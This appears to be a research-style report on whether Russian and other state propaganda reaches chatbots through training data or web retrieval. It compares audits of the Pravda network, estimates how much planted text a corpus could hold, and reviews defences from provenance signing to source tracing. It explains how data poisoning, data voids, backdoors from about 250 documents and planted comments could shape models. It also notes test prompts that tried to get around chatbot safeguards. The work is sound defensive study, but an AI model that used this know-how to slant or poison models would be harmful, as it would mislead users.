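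DFRLab lists several limits to the audit. A page in Common Crawl may never reach a given model, and some developers already exclude the network by name, as *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports. Llama 3.1 is also about two generations behind the leading models, and nobody can reconstruct a whole training corpus by asking a model to complete articles. These limits are hard to reconcile with DFRLab's headline conclusion that training data "has already been compromised". The audit shows that Llama learned the wording of one RT article and a few press releases, and that later models could be trained on far more Pravda text. DFRLab also cites the 250-document result as a reason for concern, but that experiment planted a backdoor, not a political slant.

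### Why two audits of chatbots disagree

Most of the public concern about the Pravda network comes from tests of finished chatbots. In March 2025 NewsGuard reported the results of a test in which it asked ten leading chatbots about 15 of the network's false claims, each in three ways. Of the 450 answers, 33.6% repeated the false claim, 48.2% refuted it and 18.2% gave no clear answer.

Alyukov and colleagues ran a similar test on 22 April 2025 and found much less repetition of false claims. They put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, asking each question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim. Another 8% or so cited the Pravda network, usually while warning readers about the claim or describing conflicting reports.

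Part of the difference comes from the questions. NewsGuard worded them in three ways. One version was neutral, a second assumed that the false claim was true, and a third imitated someone trying to produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting around a chatbot's safeguards. NewsGuard did not report separate results for the three versions, so its overall figure doesn't measure how often a curious person would be misled. One of its questions was "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" Truth Social, President Trump's social media platform, had never been available in Ukraine, but six of the ten chatbots accepted the premise and explained the supposed ban.

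The two teams also scored answers differently. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with only a caveat urging caution. Alyukov and colleagues counted an answer only if it confirmed the claim. In their test, 30 answers cited Pravda sites without using them to support a falsehood. If all 30 had counted as misinformation, the total would have risen to about 12%, still far below NewsGuard's figure. Some cautious answers that cited other sources might also have counted under NewsGuard's rule, but the paper does not give enough detail to count them.

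The choice of chatbots probably mattered too. Gemini supported false claims in 13.5% of its answers and produced about two-thirds of all the supporting answers in the second test. NewsGuard tested six services that Alyukov and colleagues did not, and it did not publish the results for each one. If a few of those performed badly, they could have raised its average considerably.

Timing is another possible explanation. Alyukov and colleagues reused five of NewsGuard's questions about a month after NewsGuard had published its report. By then, a chatbot that searched the web could find articles refuting some of the claims. When Radina tried two of the claims on ChatGPT and Copilot later in 2025, both chatbots called them false and linked to fact-checkers. This was a very small test, but it suggests that publicity about a false story can change how chatbots answer the questions researchers use.

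### Training or retrieval

NewsGuard's headline figure counts answers that repeated a falsehood, so it does not measure the Pravda network's influence. Of the 450 answers, about 151 repeated a falsehood and only 56 linked to the network, and some of those 56 refuted the claim. At least 95 answers therefore repeated a falsehood without linking to a Pravda site. The chatbots may have found the same stories elsewhere, because the network copies everything it publishes. Two of the ten chatbots did not cite sources at all.

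The second audit supports the same conclusion. Nearly all the links to Pravda sites came from Copilot, while Gemini gave most of the answers that supported false claims. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a falsehood. A chatbot can therefore cite the network without endorsing its claims, or repeat those claims without citing it.

When a chatbot linked to the network, it had almost certainly found the page through retrieval. Some of the stories NewsGuard used were only weeks old, including a false report from February 2025 that Ukrainian soldiers had burned an effigy of Trump, and training data is rarely that recent. Common Crawl had also contained only 37 of the network's English pages a few months earlier, though some developers run their own crawlers. Neither team compared results with web search on and off, so the other false answers could also have come from a model's training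 or its tendency to agree with the user.

News coverage often missed the distinction between retrieved data and training data. NewsGuard's opening sentence describes an attempt to infiltrate "retrieved data", but Meduza's headline was *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots*. NewsGuard encouraged the confusion by later warning about the effect of flooding training data with false claims, which its audit did not test.

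### Data voids

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the links they found to data voids, which are subjects with so little reliable text that a few sources dominate. Researchers first used the term for search engines. The same problem affects chatbots that search the web, because they rely on whatever the search returns.

Their evidence is which questions produced the links. Three of the 13 questions concerned well-known false claims that major news organisations had already refuted, and none of the 96 answers to these cited Pravda. All 34 answers with links came from narrower questions. Fourteen were responses to NewsGuard's questions, and 20 were responses to questions that closely matched obscure Pravda stories, such as those about biological laboratories in Armenia. If the network had broadly influenced the chatbots, that influence should have appeared in answers on familiar subjects too.

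This is good evidence of how the links came to appear, but weaker evidence of what the operators intended. A network could set out to influence AI systems and succeed only where it has no competition. Alyukov and colleagues argue that such a network would concentrate on obscure subjects, whereas Pravda translates everything its sources publish. But an operator who reposts everything will include many subjects that few other sites cover, without having to look for them.

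False stories are especially likely to create data voids, because reputable outlets do not usually report that something didn't happen. Sadeghi (2025), in *AI and Data Voids*, describes a claim in Russian state media that a nonexistent Danish pilot named Jepp Hansen had died in a missile strike on Ukraine. The name had previously belonged only to an obscure nineteenth-century immigrant to the United States, so searches for it would mostly return the Russian story, and several chatbots repeated it. Sadeghi, an editor at NewsGuard, contrasts this with the killing of civilians in Bucha in 2022, which news organisations covered extensively in many languages. All but one of the chatbots NewsGuard tested correctly blamed Russian forces for those killings.

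The same problem can affect a whole language. Sadeghi cites tests by *The Times* and a Nordic research group in which chatbots were especially likely to cite Pravda articles in Gaelic, Finnish, Swedish, Danish and Norwegian. The network can automatically translate articles into such languages at almost no cost.

Alyukov and colleagues call their audit preliminary. It used only 13 questions, and the repeated answers to each one are not independent. They could not rule out that models sometimes made up answers, although different chatbots tended to give the same false answers and none invented web addresses. Kurek, Bonilla and others at the University of Michigan have designed a larger test that could settle part of the question. *The Pravda Network and its Impacts on Large Language Models* describes how they turn the network's headlines into 10,000 prompts, some with the original wording and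 some reworded. If links to the network appear mainly with the original wording, users would rarely see them unless they had already come across the story.

### Newer audits

In July 2026 the British think tank Demos published a study of another Russian site, the Foundation to Battle Injustice. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Wagner mercenary group, founded the site, which presents itself as a human rights organisation and is under EU and US sanctions. The researchers took 50 claims from ten of its articles and asked five models about them in English, French and German. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, a news article by Nilsson-Julien, reports that the models endorsed the site's claims or treated them as a legitimate part of the debate in 16.6% of answers. Another 30.9% of answers discussed the subject without mentioning that the source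 was under sanctions, and about 52% rejected the claims.

One of these claims was that Ukraine was putting the bodies of dead soldiers into meat products, and GPT-4.1 Mini cited the site's article as evidence for it. OpenAI replied that it had since retired the model and had offered it only to software developers, not in ChatGPT. The result shows that a working model could accept an absurd claim from a site with a respectable name, but it doesn't show how often ChatGPT's users would have seen it.

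Demos also looked for evidence that the site's operators had AI systems in mind. Carl Miller, who co-wrote the study, reports that 98% of the pages the team checked let crawlers use as much text as they liked. In *AI Manipulation* (2026), he presents this as part of a systematic effort to suit machines. A critical blog post, flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG*, objects that a common website tool turns this setting on automatically. The objection is sound, since the same setting appears on ordinary news pages, including Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026). The setting shows that an operator did not try to limit excerpts, which is true of much of the web.

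The Euronews article concerns a separate test by Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group. The group asked six chatbots for news from RT, Sputnik and other Russian outlets that the EU has banned, and three provided full summaries with links and quotations. The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026) names three of the chatbots involved. The results are evidence that chatbots can weaken a ban on particular outlets, but not evidence of manipulation, because the testers asked for those outlets by name.

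The highest figures come from *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs*, published by the Global Disinformation Index (GDI) in October 2026. GDI wrote questions about claims that appeared on pro-Kremlin sites but had little or no mainstream coverage. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large, both with web search, each repeated the claim in about 70% of 128 answers. That count includes answers that named the source and warned that nobody had confirmed the story. Mistral presented the claim as true in 48% of the answers that repeated it (about 34% of all its answers), and Claude did so in 28% (about 20% of all its answers).

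For one question, the researchers asked Mistral eight times whether Russia had captured the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which GDI says had not happened. Mistral sometimes stated that Russia had taken the village, sometimes attributed the claim to the Russian defence ministry, and at least once found no evidence for it. A test that asks each question only once could therefore give a misleading result for any particular claim.

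GDI also found that Claude sometimes searched the web without listing the pages it had used. Counting only links, as several of these audits partly do, would miss those sources. In GDI's blocklist test, removing 191 sites from Claude's search results did not clearly change how often Claude agreed with the claims, which suggests that the network's domains are only part of the problem. In May 2025, NewsGuard similarly noticed that some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda sites but still repeated the same stories from other Russian sources.

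The four main audits asked different kinds of questions and counted different things as failures.

| Audit | Questions | Answers | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 false stories, each asked about in three ways | 450 | Repeating the claim, even with a caution | 33.6% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 questions, most about obscure claims | 416 | Confirming the claim | 5% |
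| Demos, July 2026 | 50 claims from one site under sanctions | 3,000 | Endorsing the claim or treating it as legitimate | 16.6% |
| GDI, October 2026 | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage | 256 | Repeating the claim, even with a warning | About 70% |

The rise from 5% to 70% does not show that chatbots became worse between 2025 and 2026, because GDI deliberately chose subjects on which search results would be poor and used the broadest definition of repetition. None of the four samples represents what people normally ask, so none shows how often ordinary answers contain Russian propaganda. Together, the results support the idea that chatbots are most vulnerable when they search for a subject that only one side has written about.

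### Other governments and commercial services

All four of these audits began with Russian claims, so they could not have discovered a campaign by another government. A March 2026 study by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, used a broader set of questions about international conflicts. It found "state-aligned propaganda" in 57% of answers, according to AllSides' *Study warns AI chatbots amplify foreign propaganda* (2026). This figure measures how often state-aligned sources appear, and a chatbot may have good reason to cite a government's own media when explaining that government's position.

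Governments could influence chatbots without building a network like Pravda. Companies already offer "generative engine optimisation", the practice of arranging web content so that AI systems are more likely to retrieve and cite it. Miller counts more than 50 such companies and cites an estimate that the market was worth about $1 billion in 2025. Most of the work is for commercial brands. Miller told Euronews that the Demos study does not accuse these companies of working for states, but warned that a state could easily use the same skills.

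Such a contract could be hard to detect from a chatbot's answers. The companies' methods include creating new pages and editing discussions on sites such as Reddit and Wikipedia, so a sponsored claim might appear on a site readers already trust.

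## How far the comparison holds

The history of covert publishing is a good guide to the manipulation of training data only if five things are true:

1. States have the motive and the patience for long campaigns.
2. The text they plant or sponsor reaches training corpora.
3. The text survives filtering.
4. It changes the answers of finished models.
5. Nobody notices for years.

All five premises would have to be true of the same text. So far the evidence comes from different kinds of text: mostly books and magazines for the first and last, official news for the second and third, and short, repeated claims about companies for much of the fourth.

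### The five premises

The historical evidence for motive and patience is strong. By the CIA's own account, the agency spent almost two decades funding and guiding supposedly private American organisations. The Eastern Bloc book programme lasted 35 years, going by Robarge's dates. President Eisenhower, quoted at the start of the agency's history, described the Cold War as resting on a belief that the American system would win "in the long run". A government that thinks this way can wait a generation for results. But these campaigns were all aimed at people. Nobody has documented a state making a comparable effort to influence training data, and Waight and colleagues believe the influence they measured was indirect and unintended.

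Researchers have measured how much openly published or scripted state text reaches training corpora, and found a lot. The evidence on text that outsiders plant on other people's websites comes from a simulation, in which Graf and colleagues estimated that about 0.13% of attempts would succeed. Evidence is missing for secretly subsidised books by independent authors, because a search for known state websites or official wording would not find them.

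Measurements and experiments support the third premise well. Researchers found state text in corpora that had already been cleaned and had at least some duplicates removed. In the simulation, the filters treated planted comments much like ordinary ones.

The fourth premise has experimental support, but the experiments used small models, and post-training removed most of the effect in some of them. The evidence from commercial models is a pattern across languages and countries, which has other possible explanations. Nobody has tested the effect of training a model on a large, varied collection of books that lean gently in one direction, which is what the CIA paid for.

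The claim that nobody notices for years is based on historical campaigns. The known ones stayed hidden for an average of 28 years, which is probably an underestimate. The one prominent modern case was exposed much sooner, when French investigators described the Pravda network about two years after it began. That case can't settle the question either, because other modern campaigns may still be undiscovered.

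### A thousand books in a training corpus

Suppose a developer included a thousand of the books the CIA sponsored in a model's training data, and each was roughly 100,000 words long, or 130,000 tokens. Together they would contain 130 million tokens, or about 0.0009% of a 15-trillion-token corpus, the size of the one used to train Meta's Llama 3.

The assumed length is, if anything, short. *Institutional Books 1.0* (Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues, 2025) analysed about a million volumes that Google had scanned for Harvard Library. They averaged about 231,000 tokens, and most had more than 100,000.

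A share of 0.0009% is very close to the lowest amount of planted text that Graf and colleagues tested, which shifted their largest model's preferences by 11.2 points before post-training and 2.3 after. But their planted text was only 40 question-and-answer pairs, or about 2,000 tokens. To reach 520,000 tokens, the model must have been trained on each pair roughly 260 times. A thousand different books would reinforce any one point far less.

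The share also changes a great deal with the assumptions.

| Assumption about the thousand books | Tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Each appears once in a corpus of 15 trillion tokens | 130 million | 0.0009% of the corpus |
| The developer gives books eight times the weight of other text | 1.04 billion | 0.007% of the corpus |
| Only a tenth of the text favours the sponsor | 13 million | 0.00009% of the corpus |
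| The developer saves them for a late stage of 225 billion tokens | 130 million | 0.06% of that stage |
| All are in Uyghur, alongside 166 million tokens of other Uyghur text | 130 million | 44% of the Uyghur text |

The extra weight in the second row comes from a real model. In *LLM-jp-4*, Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026) describe how they chose the training mix for a family of Japanese models. They trained a test model on 400 billion tokens from each of 13 mixtures and compared the results on Japanese-language tasks. The mixture they chose gave books, Wikipedia and academic papers a weight of 8, and English web pages a weight of 4, 1 or 0, depending on how educational a classifier judged them to be.

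A passage with a weight of 8 was eight times as likely to come up in training as one with a weight of 1. The main Japanese web text had a weight of 4, and the model was trained on it about once in the first phase, so it would have been trained on a typical book about twice, not eight times. Books did not get their weight of 8 for careful editing, since Reddit posts had the same weight, as did Japanese news and the minutes of Japan's parliament.

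Other developers also favour some sources, but not always books. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a corpus of openly licensed and public-domain text, repeats open-access books and scientific papers from arXiv six times. It uses books from before 1929 only once, and only a quarter of a library of works on biodiversity. Ettinger and colleagues increased arXiv papers from 21.4 billion tokens in the text available for Olmo 3 to 50.8 billion in the pretraining mix. They also suggest that a small but valuable source may have little effect in pretraining and is better saved for the next stage.

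Books sometimes do appear late in training. *Apertus* (2025) used part of the Harvard collection to train another open model to handle long documents. Books made up about a tenth of the roughly 225 billion tokens in that stage. A thousand books' share of such a stage would be about 67 times their share of the whole corpus, and late text tends to have more influence.

The percentage in the Uyghur example is only illustrative because it is based on an assumed average of 1,000 tokens for each of the 166,000 Uyghur pages in the FineWeb2 corpus, but a thousand books would still be an enormous addition. The same applies to data voids in any language. For example, a few books about an obscure political party could outweigh everything else a model learns about it.

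The original figure could also be too low, because reviews, extracts and quotations repeat a book's main claims on other pages. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) tested repetition by inserting passages from books and other text into training data up to 256 times, and found that memorization depended on how often a passage appeared relative to the size of the corpus. The same number of copies led to less memorization in a corpus of 500 billion tokens than in one of 100 billion.

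The books' share of the corpus probably matters more than their number, because a political slant has to compete with other text, though nobody has tested this directly with books. This seems to conflict with the finding by Souly and colleagues that about 250 documents could create a backdoor however large the corpus was, but a backdoor faces no competing text.

There are equally good reasons to think 0.0009% overstates the books' influence. Many of the CIA's books had little to do with its political message, including a Swahili translation of Machiavelli and the books about wildlife. The magazines were just as varied. *Encounter* published Nancy Mitford's essay on how the English upper class speaks, which would teach a model little about American foreign policy. According to the Los Angeles Review of Books, there are only a handful of documented cases in which Michael Josselson, the CIA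 officer at the Congress for Cultural Freedom, actually blocked an article in *Encounter*.

A small share of the training data may also have almost no effect, even if it is repeated many times. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that mixed invented biographies with web text. A model with 70 million weights learned almost none of the facts when biographies made up a fifth of its training text, even after each one had appeared about 3,000 times. It began to learn them once the biographies' share passed about 30%. Gu and colleagues attribute this to the model's limited capacity, which training uses for whatever most improves predictions overall. The threshold is lower for larger models, so these percentages do not apply to a commercial chatbot. The experiment also measured exact facts, and a model might pick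 up a general tone more easily.

Deduplication would remove reprints and near-identical editions, but not translations. Copyright could exclude many more of the books. Harvard, for example, released only volumes with no known copyright, and fewer than 1% of the dated volumes in its scanned collection are from the 1950s and 1960s. Developers give books extra weight, but this doesn't help a sponsor whose books are not in the corpus. Post-training would then weaken any remaining slant, perhaps greatly.

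### Respected outlets and mass-produced pages

A campaign can work slowly, by placing a modest amount of text in outlets that people already trust, as the CIA did with *Encounter*, or quickly, by filling new websites with huge numbers of pages, as the Pravda network does.

Slow campaigns cost more per page because they need writers, editors and intermediaries, but the total depends on whether the sponsor can use somebody else's reputation. Britain's Information Research Department paid its small publishing company about £9,000 a year and relied on established authors and publishers. South Africa's government had to build a newspaper from nothing and spent about 32 million rand. A fast campaign needs little more than software and websites, but its low cost per page is an advantage only if the pages end up in a training corpus, and most may not.

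Filters are more likely to remove mass-produced pages. Deduplication removes many of the copies, and some developers exclude the Pravda network by name. The mixture that Liu and colleagues chose gave no weight to low-scoring English web pages. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes an even stricter choice, in which the developers repeated their best text two to six times and left out the middle tiers. A polished article on a well-linked site should do much better. But Li and colleagues found that many respected publishers now block crawlers. An article secretly placed in an independent newspaper might therefore never reach a corpus unless the developer had bought the newspaper's archive, while a state's own website is usually open to crawlers.

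Fast campaigns are easier to expose because the evidence is public. Anyone can notice the same story on a site about North Korea and on another about Syria. With a slow campaign, investigators usually need financial records or an insider. But a slow campaign also involves more people who might talk, and *The Citizen* lasted only about two years before its secret came out.

The aims of persuading people and influencing a model also conflict. Josselson, who was responsible for more than twenty magazines in 1964, called *Encounter* "our greatest asset" that year, according to Harding's *'Our greatest asset'*. Much of its value came from variety and open disagreement, which made it credible to sceptical readers. Waight and colleagues, however, expect institutions to influence models most when they repeat key ideas in consistent words. Gu and colleagues found that models learned more from a small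 dataset when it contained fewer facts or stated them more compactly, so that each fact appeared more often. A magazine like *Encounter* would therefore be poor material for slanting a model. Repetitive text would work better, but deduplication and human investigators are more likely to catch it.

### What has changed since the Cold War

During the Cold War, a convincing article in a foreign language needed a skilled writer. Language models can now produce fluent text in many languages for almost nothing. The Pravda network's clumsy translations are therefore a poor guide to future campaigns, and quality filters may not remove cheaply produced text. A sponsor would also need fewer people, which could make exposure less likely. Insiders such as Michael Wood of the National Student Association were important in uncovering the CIA's funding.

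Crawlers and filters have partly replaced editors as gatekeepers. A state could flatter or bribe an editor, or choose one who already held the right opinions, but the editor could also become suspicious, refuse an article or confess years later. Software applies the same rules to billions of pages without investigating who paid for them. Its mistakes are therefore consistent, and text that gets past one developer's filters may get past others that use the same tools. These mistakes are also easier to correct on a large scale, because a developer can change one rule to exclude a whole network from the next corpus, whereas nobody could recall every subsidised book from libraries.

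One model can also reach far more people than a book could. A British book club counted more than 300,000 copies of the Background Books, while millions of people put questions to the same few chatbots. Waight and colleagues warn that a model can "launder" a government's message by separating it from its source. A regular reader of *Encounter* could notice, as O'Brien did, that the magazine rarely criticised America's allies, but a chatbot's user sees a single answer and has no editorial record to check for such a pattern.

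That concentration also helps investigators, who can ask a chatbot the same question a hundred times, change one word or switch languages, and compare the results. Nobody could test *Encounter*'s readers this way, which is partly why the magazine's influence remains uncertain.

Finally, developers replace their models every year or two, while a library book can stay on the shelf for decades. A model trained from scratch has learned nothing from the old corpus, so planted text has to get through the filters again. Wei and colleagues also found that a model can forget a passage if it stops appearing during training. But developers reuse old crawls. FineWeb, for example, includes pages from 2013, so an article can enter a new model's training data long after its website has closed. Retraining lets developers remove text they know was planted, but text from a sponsor they haven't identified can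 remain.

### Easier ways to influence a chatbot

A state that wants chatbots to repeat its position has quicker options than publishing books and waiting for the next model. It can publish a web page that a chatbot might find through search, and check the answers within days. When Li and colleagues gave models state media articles along with questions about disputed territories, some of the answers changed a great deal. A government can also regulate the companies that build chatbots, as China does. Influence through training is slower and less reliable, and the sponsor might never find out whether it worked.

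A state may not have to choose between manipulating training data and using easier routes such as regulation or search results. A page written for human readers or search engines can also end up in a training corpus, at no extra cost to the state. The easier routes also have limits, since regulation works best on companies that a government can punish, and a search operator can drop a site once someone identifies it. The influence of text that a model has already learned from is much harder to remove, and users have no link to check.

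Uncertainty about results would not necessarily deter a government from trying to manipulate AI training data. The CIA and Britain's Information Research Department both paid for covert publishing for decades without good evidence that the publications changed anyone's mind.

These replies work well for text that states already publish for other reasons, where any influence on models is a side effect. They are much less convincing for a long, secret campaign designed mainly to influence training data. Such a campaign would have to achieve something that retrieval could not, and there is no evidence yet that one would. This could change if search operators became much better at excluding state-run sites, or if more people used models without web search, because influencing training data would then be more useful to a state.

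## Tracing and labelling sources as a defence

A record of where a text came from can show up to four things: whether the file is unaltered, who published it, who wrote it and who paid for it. Most technical defences deal with the first two, but Cold War sponsors mainly hid who paid.

### A 1958 essay from *Encounter*

Suppose *Encounter* had been able to attach a perfect digital record to an essay in 1958. The record would have correctly shown that the magazine published the essay, that the named contributor wrote it and that nobody had changed the words since. Only the entry on funding would have been misleading, even if nobody filling it in had lied. An honest editor would have named the Congress for Cultural Freedom as the source of the subsidy, and most people at the Congress would have named the Farfield Foundation. The CIA was one step further back, and tracing the money to it took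 tax records and insiders.

The four questions have different answers for other texts, as the table shows by comparing what each appeared to be with what it was.

| Text | Is the file unaltered? | Stated publisher or sender | Stated author | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Encounter* essay, 1958 | Yes | True | True | Hidden |
| *The Penkovskiy Papers*, 1965 | Yes | True | False | Hidden |
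| Scripted article in a Chinese commercial newspaper | Yes | True | Hidden | Unclear |
| KGB letter in the name of the Ku Klux Klan, 1984 | Yes | False | False | Hidden |

A check for tampering would have passed all four. A check on the publisher would have caught only the forged letter.

### Signed content

The best-known standard for recording a file's origin and history comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Its "Content Credential" is a list of statements about a file, such as who created or edited it and which earlier files went into it. Software ties the list to the file, so any later change to the file invalidates the credential. The issuer then signs the credential with the same type of certificate that secure websites use.

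C2PA's *Content Credentials* specification bases trust on the signer's identity. A credential establishes that its statements are in the right form, that nobody has tampered with them and that the signer is on a list of trusted signers, but not whether the statements are true (C2PA, 2025). *Encounter* could have qualified as a signer. The standard also lets signers add their own statements, so a publisher could declare its funding, but the software would sign the declaration even if it were false.

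Credentials would be more useful against impersonation. If a newspaper signed everything it published, a forged article in its name would lack a valid signature. But signing is voluntary, and while many honest publishers don't do it, a missing signature is only weak evidence of forgery.

Web text poses a further problem because its credentials may not survive preparation for training. Version 2.4 of the standard defines ways to attach credentials to web pages and to plain text, the latter using invisible characters that survive copying and pasting, according to the software library *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*. Text extraction would probably discard a credential stored in the page's code, and cutting or cleaning the text would invalidate one stored in it. A developer would have to check each credential on the original page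 and save the result with the extracted text.

### Lists of state outlets

An easier defence is to exclude or label pages by web address. State Media Monitor classifies the outlets, but a filter also needs their web addresses. Li and colleagues had a language model suggest addresses, then checked them by hand, which produced a list of 1,183 addresses for 640 outlets in 173 countries. Checking a corpus against such a list takes very little computing.

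The list would catch an article on a state broadcaster's own site but miss copies on unlisted sites, which held most of the matching pages in the Chinese corpus. It can also miss outlets in older crawls if their addresses have since changed, because it gives current addresses.

Some corpora don't record web addresses reliably. CulturaX combines five collections of web text, and two of them have this problem, according to *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, a page on the companion website to the *Nature* paper. By the page's figures, those two collections contain about 48 million of CulturaX's 189.5 million Chinese documents, or a quarter.

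Independent outlets can also carry a state's words. In *Exposing the obscured influence of state-controlled media via causal inference*, Schlessinger and colleagues (2025) estimated that when other Russian outlets used a quotation after state-controlled media had used it, the state media's use was the cause 24.2% of the time on average. For the radio station Echo of Moscow, their example of an independent outlet, the figure was 24.7%. This doesn't prove that the outlets were spreading propaganda, since a reporter may quote a minister to criticise what was said. But a developer can block every state web address and still train on much of what state media chose to quote.

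### Filtering Russian text for TildeOpen

*TildeOpen LLM* describes how the Latvian company Tilde filtered the training data for TildeOpen, a model with 30 billion weights for 34 European languages. The developers first removed blacklisted sites, including those that Latvia's media regulator had restricted. They then examined the remaining Russian text itself and still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda and strongly anti-Western articles.

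They then used software to sort the Russian documents into 200 groups according to which words tended to occur together. They deleted every group whose keywords related to geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

The method can catch propaganda on an unknown site, but it selects text by subject, not sponsor, so it could remove an exiled journalist's report on the war along with a ministry's article about it. It could also create a data void, because a few propaganda articles that ended up in other groups might then make up most of the model's Russian training text about the war. One-sided text in the other 33 languages was filtered only by the address lists and the ordinary quality rules.

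It is also unclear whether the model's answers improved, because the five benchmarks Tilde used test grammar, reading comprehension and general or exam knowledge, not political slant.

### Matching known wording

Comparing a corpus with a state's own scripts can find copies wherever they appear, including on pages that a list of web addresses would miss. Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2026) quotes one of the *Nature* paper's authors on how official phrasing moves through reposts and ordinary pages "until it looks like part of the broader information environment".

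The results depend on the reference collection. Waight and colleagues repeated their search with more than seven million articles from Xinhua, China's largest state news agency, and nearly 90,000 transcripts of state television news. This raised the match rate even for pages about football and the weather, because state media also publish ordinary news. A developer who deleted every matching page would lose harmless football reports, and probably some essays that quote official slogans to attack them.

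A filter that uses a narrower collection makes fewer such mistakes but misses more. Waight and colleagues say theirs captured only part of the Chinese state's direct intervention and almost none of its indirect effects. The method also needs a script to search for. *Encounter*'s contributors wrote their own essays, so a filter would have had no script to compare them with.

### Comments and changing pages

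Graf and colleagues propose several countermeasures against text that outsiders add to other people's pages, but give no success rates. They mainly propose treating readers' comments separately from the article above them. Current filters judge a page as a whole, so a planted comment can enter a corpus if the article is well written. A developer could delete comments before extraction or put them through a separate, stricter filter. Either would remove little text, because few pages have comments, but some of that text would be genuine discussion and readers' corrections.

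A developer could also give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, or compare successive crawls and flag pages with new comments. Honest comments accumulate over time too, so a flag would justify a closer look but not automatic deletion. The comparison also works only for pages crawled at least twice.

Website owners could act earlier by requiring accounts, limiting how quickly people can post or using moderation tools. WordPress, a publishing system, runs 85.2% of the pages with comments, so better protection in WordPress would reach most of them. None of these measures would affect an article that a publisher had accepted and printed as its own.

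### Tracing an answer to its sources

An investigator can start with a chatbot's answer and look for its sources, rather than search a corpus for suspicious text. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for the Allen Institute's open models. The tool's index lists every position in the training data, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows, so software can find a passage without reading the whole corpus. The tool finds the longest stretches of an answer that occur word for word in the training data, keeps the most unusual ones, and shows up to ten documents for each.

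OLMoTrace searches 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens, for one model with 32 billion weights. In a test on 98 conversations, a search took 4.46 seconds on average. GPT-4o rated the relevance of the documents on a scale from 0 to 3, and the average was 1.82 for the top document and 1.50 for the top five. The matches are useful leads, but many are only loosely related to the answer.

If a chatbot used an official slogan, the tool could show which pages in the training data contained it and, for most pretraining documents, the original web address. Its developers stress that it cannot show that those pages caused the answer. The tool needs the complete training data, so only the company behind a commercial model could run it on that model.

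Exact matching can fail when wording changes slightly. In preliminary tests on computer code, *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) compared OLMoTrace with another tracing system after changing the names in each snippet. OLMoTrace did better on snippets of seven tokens. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, its score for ranking the true source near the top was 30 to 45 percentage points lower than the other system's, because each changed name broke the match. A translated article would presumably be even harder to trace.

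The judgement in an answer may also be harder to trace than the words around it. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace to study a model's answers to moral questions. Of the words that matched training text, 86% were in the model's intermediate reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in its decision. A decision may be just a few words long, which could explain much of the difference. Still, a verdict such as "yes, the elections were fair" is too common to trace to any one source.

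Searching by meaning avoids some of these problems. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a system that retrieves the training passages most similar in content to an answer, so it could find a paraphrase. Its developers call this similarity a proxy for influence, not a causal account. The classical alternative estimates how an answer would change if a document had been missing from training, but it requires too much computation for a model of that size.

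Any of these tools would trace a sentence from *Encounter* to *Encounter*. Someone would still have to investigate the magazine's finances.

### Auditing a crawl before training

DFRLab recommends searching archives such as Common Crawl for propaganda before anyone trains on them. This costs far less than retraining a model, and one audit can serve every developer who uses the same crawl. DFRLab thinks smaller companies and makers of open-weight models would benefit most, because they rely more on public data and are less likely to filter it rigorously.

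DFRLab knew what to look for because the research group CheckFirst maintains a public database of the Pravda network's articles. An auditor without such a list could look for unusual patterns, such as a site whose archived pages increase a thousandfold in a year, as happened with the network's English site. But a magazine that published a dozen essays a month would not show such a pattern.

### Disclosure rules

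Laws can help reveal who paid for published material by requiring sponsors or their agents to identify themselves. The US Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 requires people who do political or publicity work in the United States for a foreign government to register with the Justice Department and label the material they distribute. A developer could use the public register to help identify sponsored sites.

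However, the Act relies on agents to declare themselves, and secret agents have a reason not to. In February 2025, the attorney general limited criminal charges under the Act to conduct resembling traditional espionage. The Act would not have exposed *Encounter* in any case, because the magazine was British and its sponsor was the American government.

The European Union's AI Act instead requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Under the official template, the summary lists the top 10% of scraped web domains by volume of text. The requirement has applied to new models since August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission could enforce it from August 2026, and developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when it took effect. The summary could reveal heavy use of a large state broadcaster's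 content, but not the use of a few thousand official articles scattered across company websites.

In May 2025, American security agencies and their counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and Britain published joint guidance on AI data security. It advises developers to track where their data came from and to use digital signatures and similar checks to detect changes. The guidance is voluntary, and such checks mainly show whether somebody has tampered with a file.

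### Disputed labels and small languages

Any filter based on ownership depends on someone's judgement of who controls an outlet. That judgement can change, as it did in 2025 when State Media Monitor reclassified the agency behind Voice of America. A single label also doesn't show why an outlet received it. A developer could instead record funding, ownership and editorial control separately, with a date for each. People would still disagree about particular outlets, but they could see which of these they disagreed about. The dates would also let an article from 2014 keep the label that fitted its publisher then.

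Removing only the outlets classed as controlled would lose a developer far more text in some languages than in others. The table shows this loss, calculated by multiplying the first two columns, using figures from Li and colleagues.

| Language | State media, as a share of pages | Controlled outlets, as a share of state media | Pages lost by removing controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|---|
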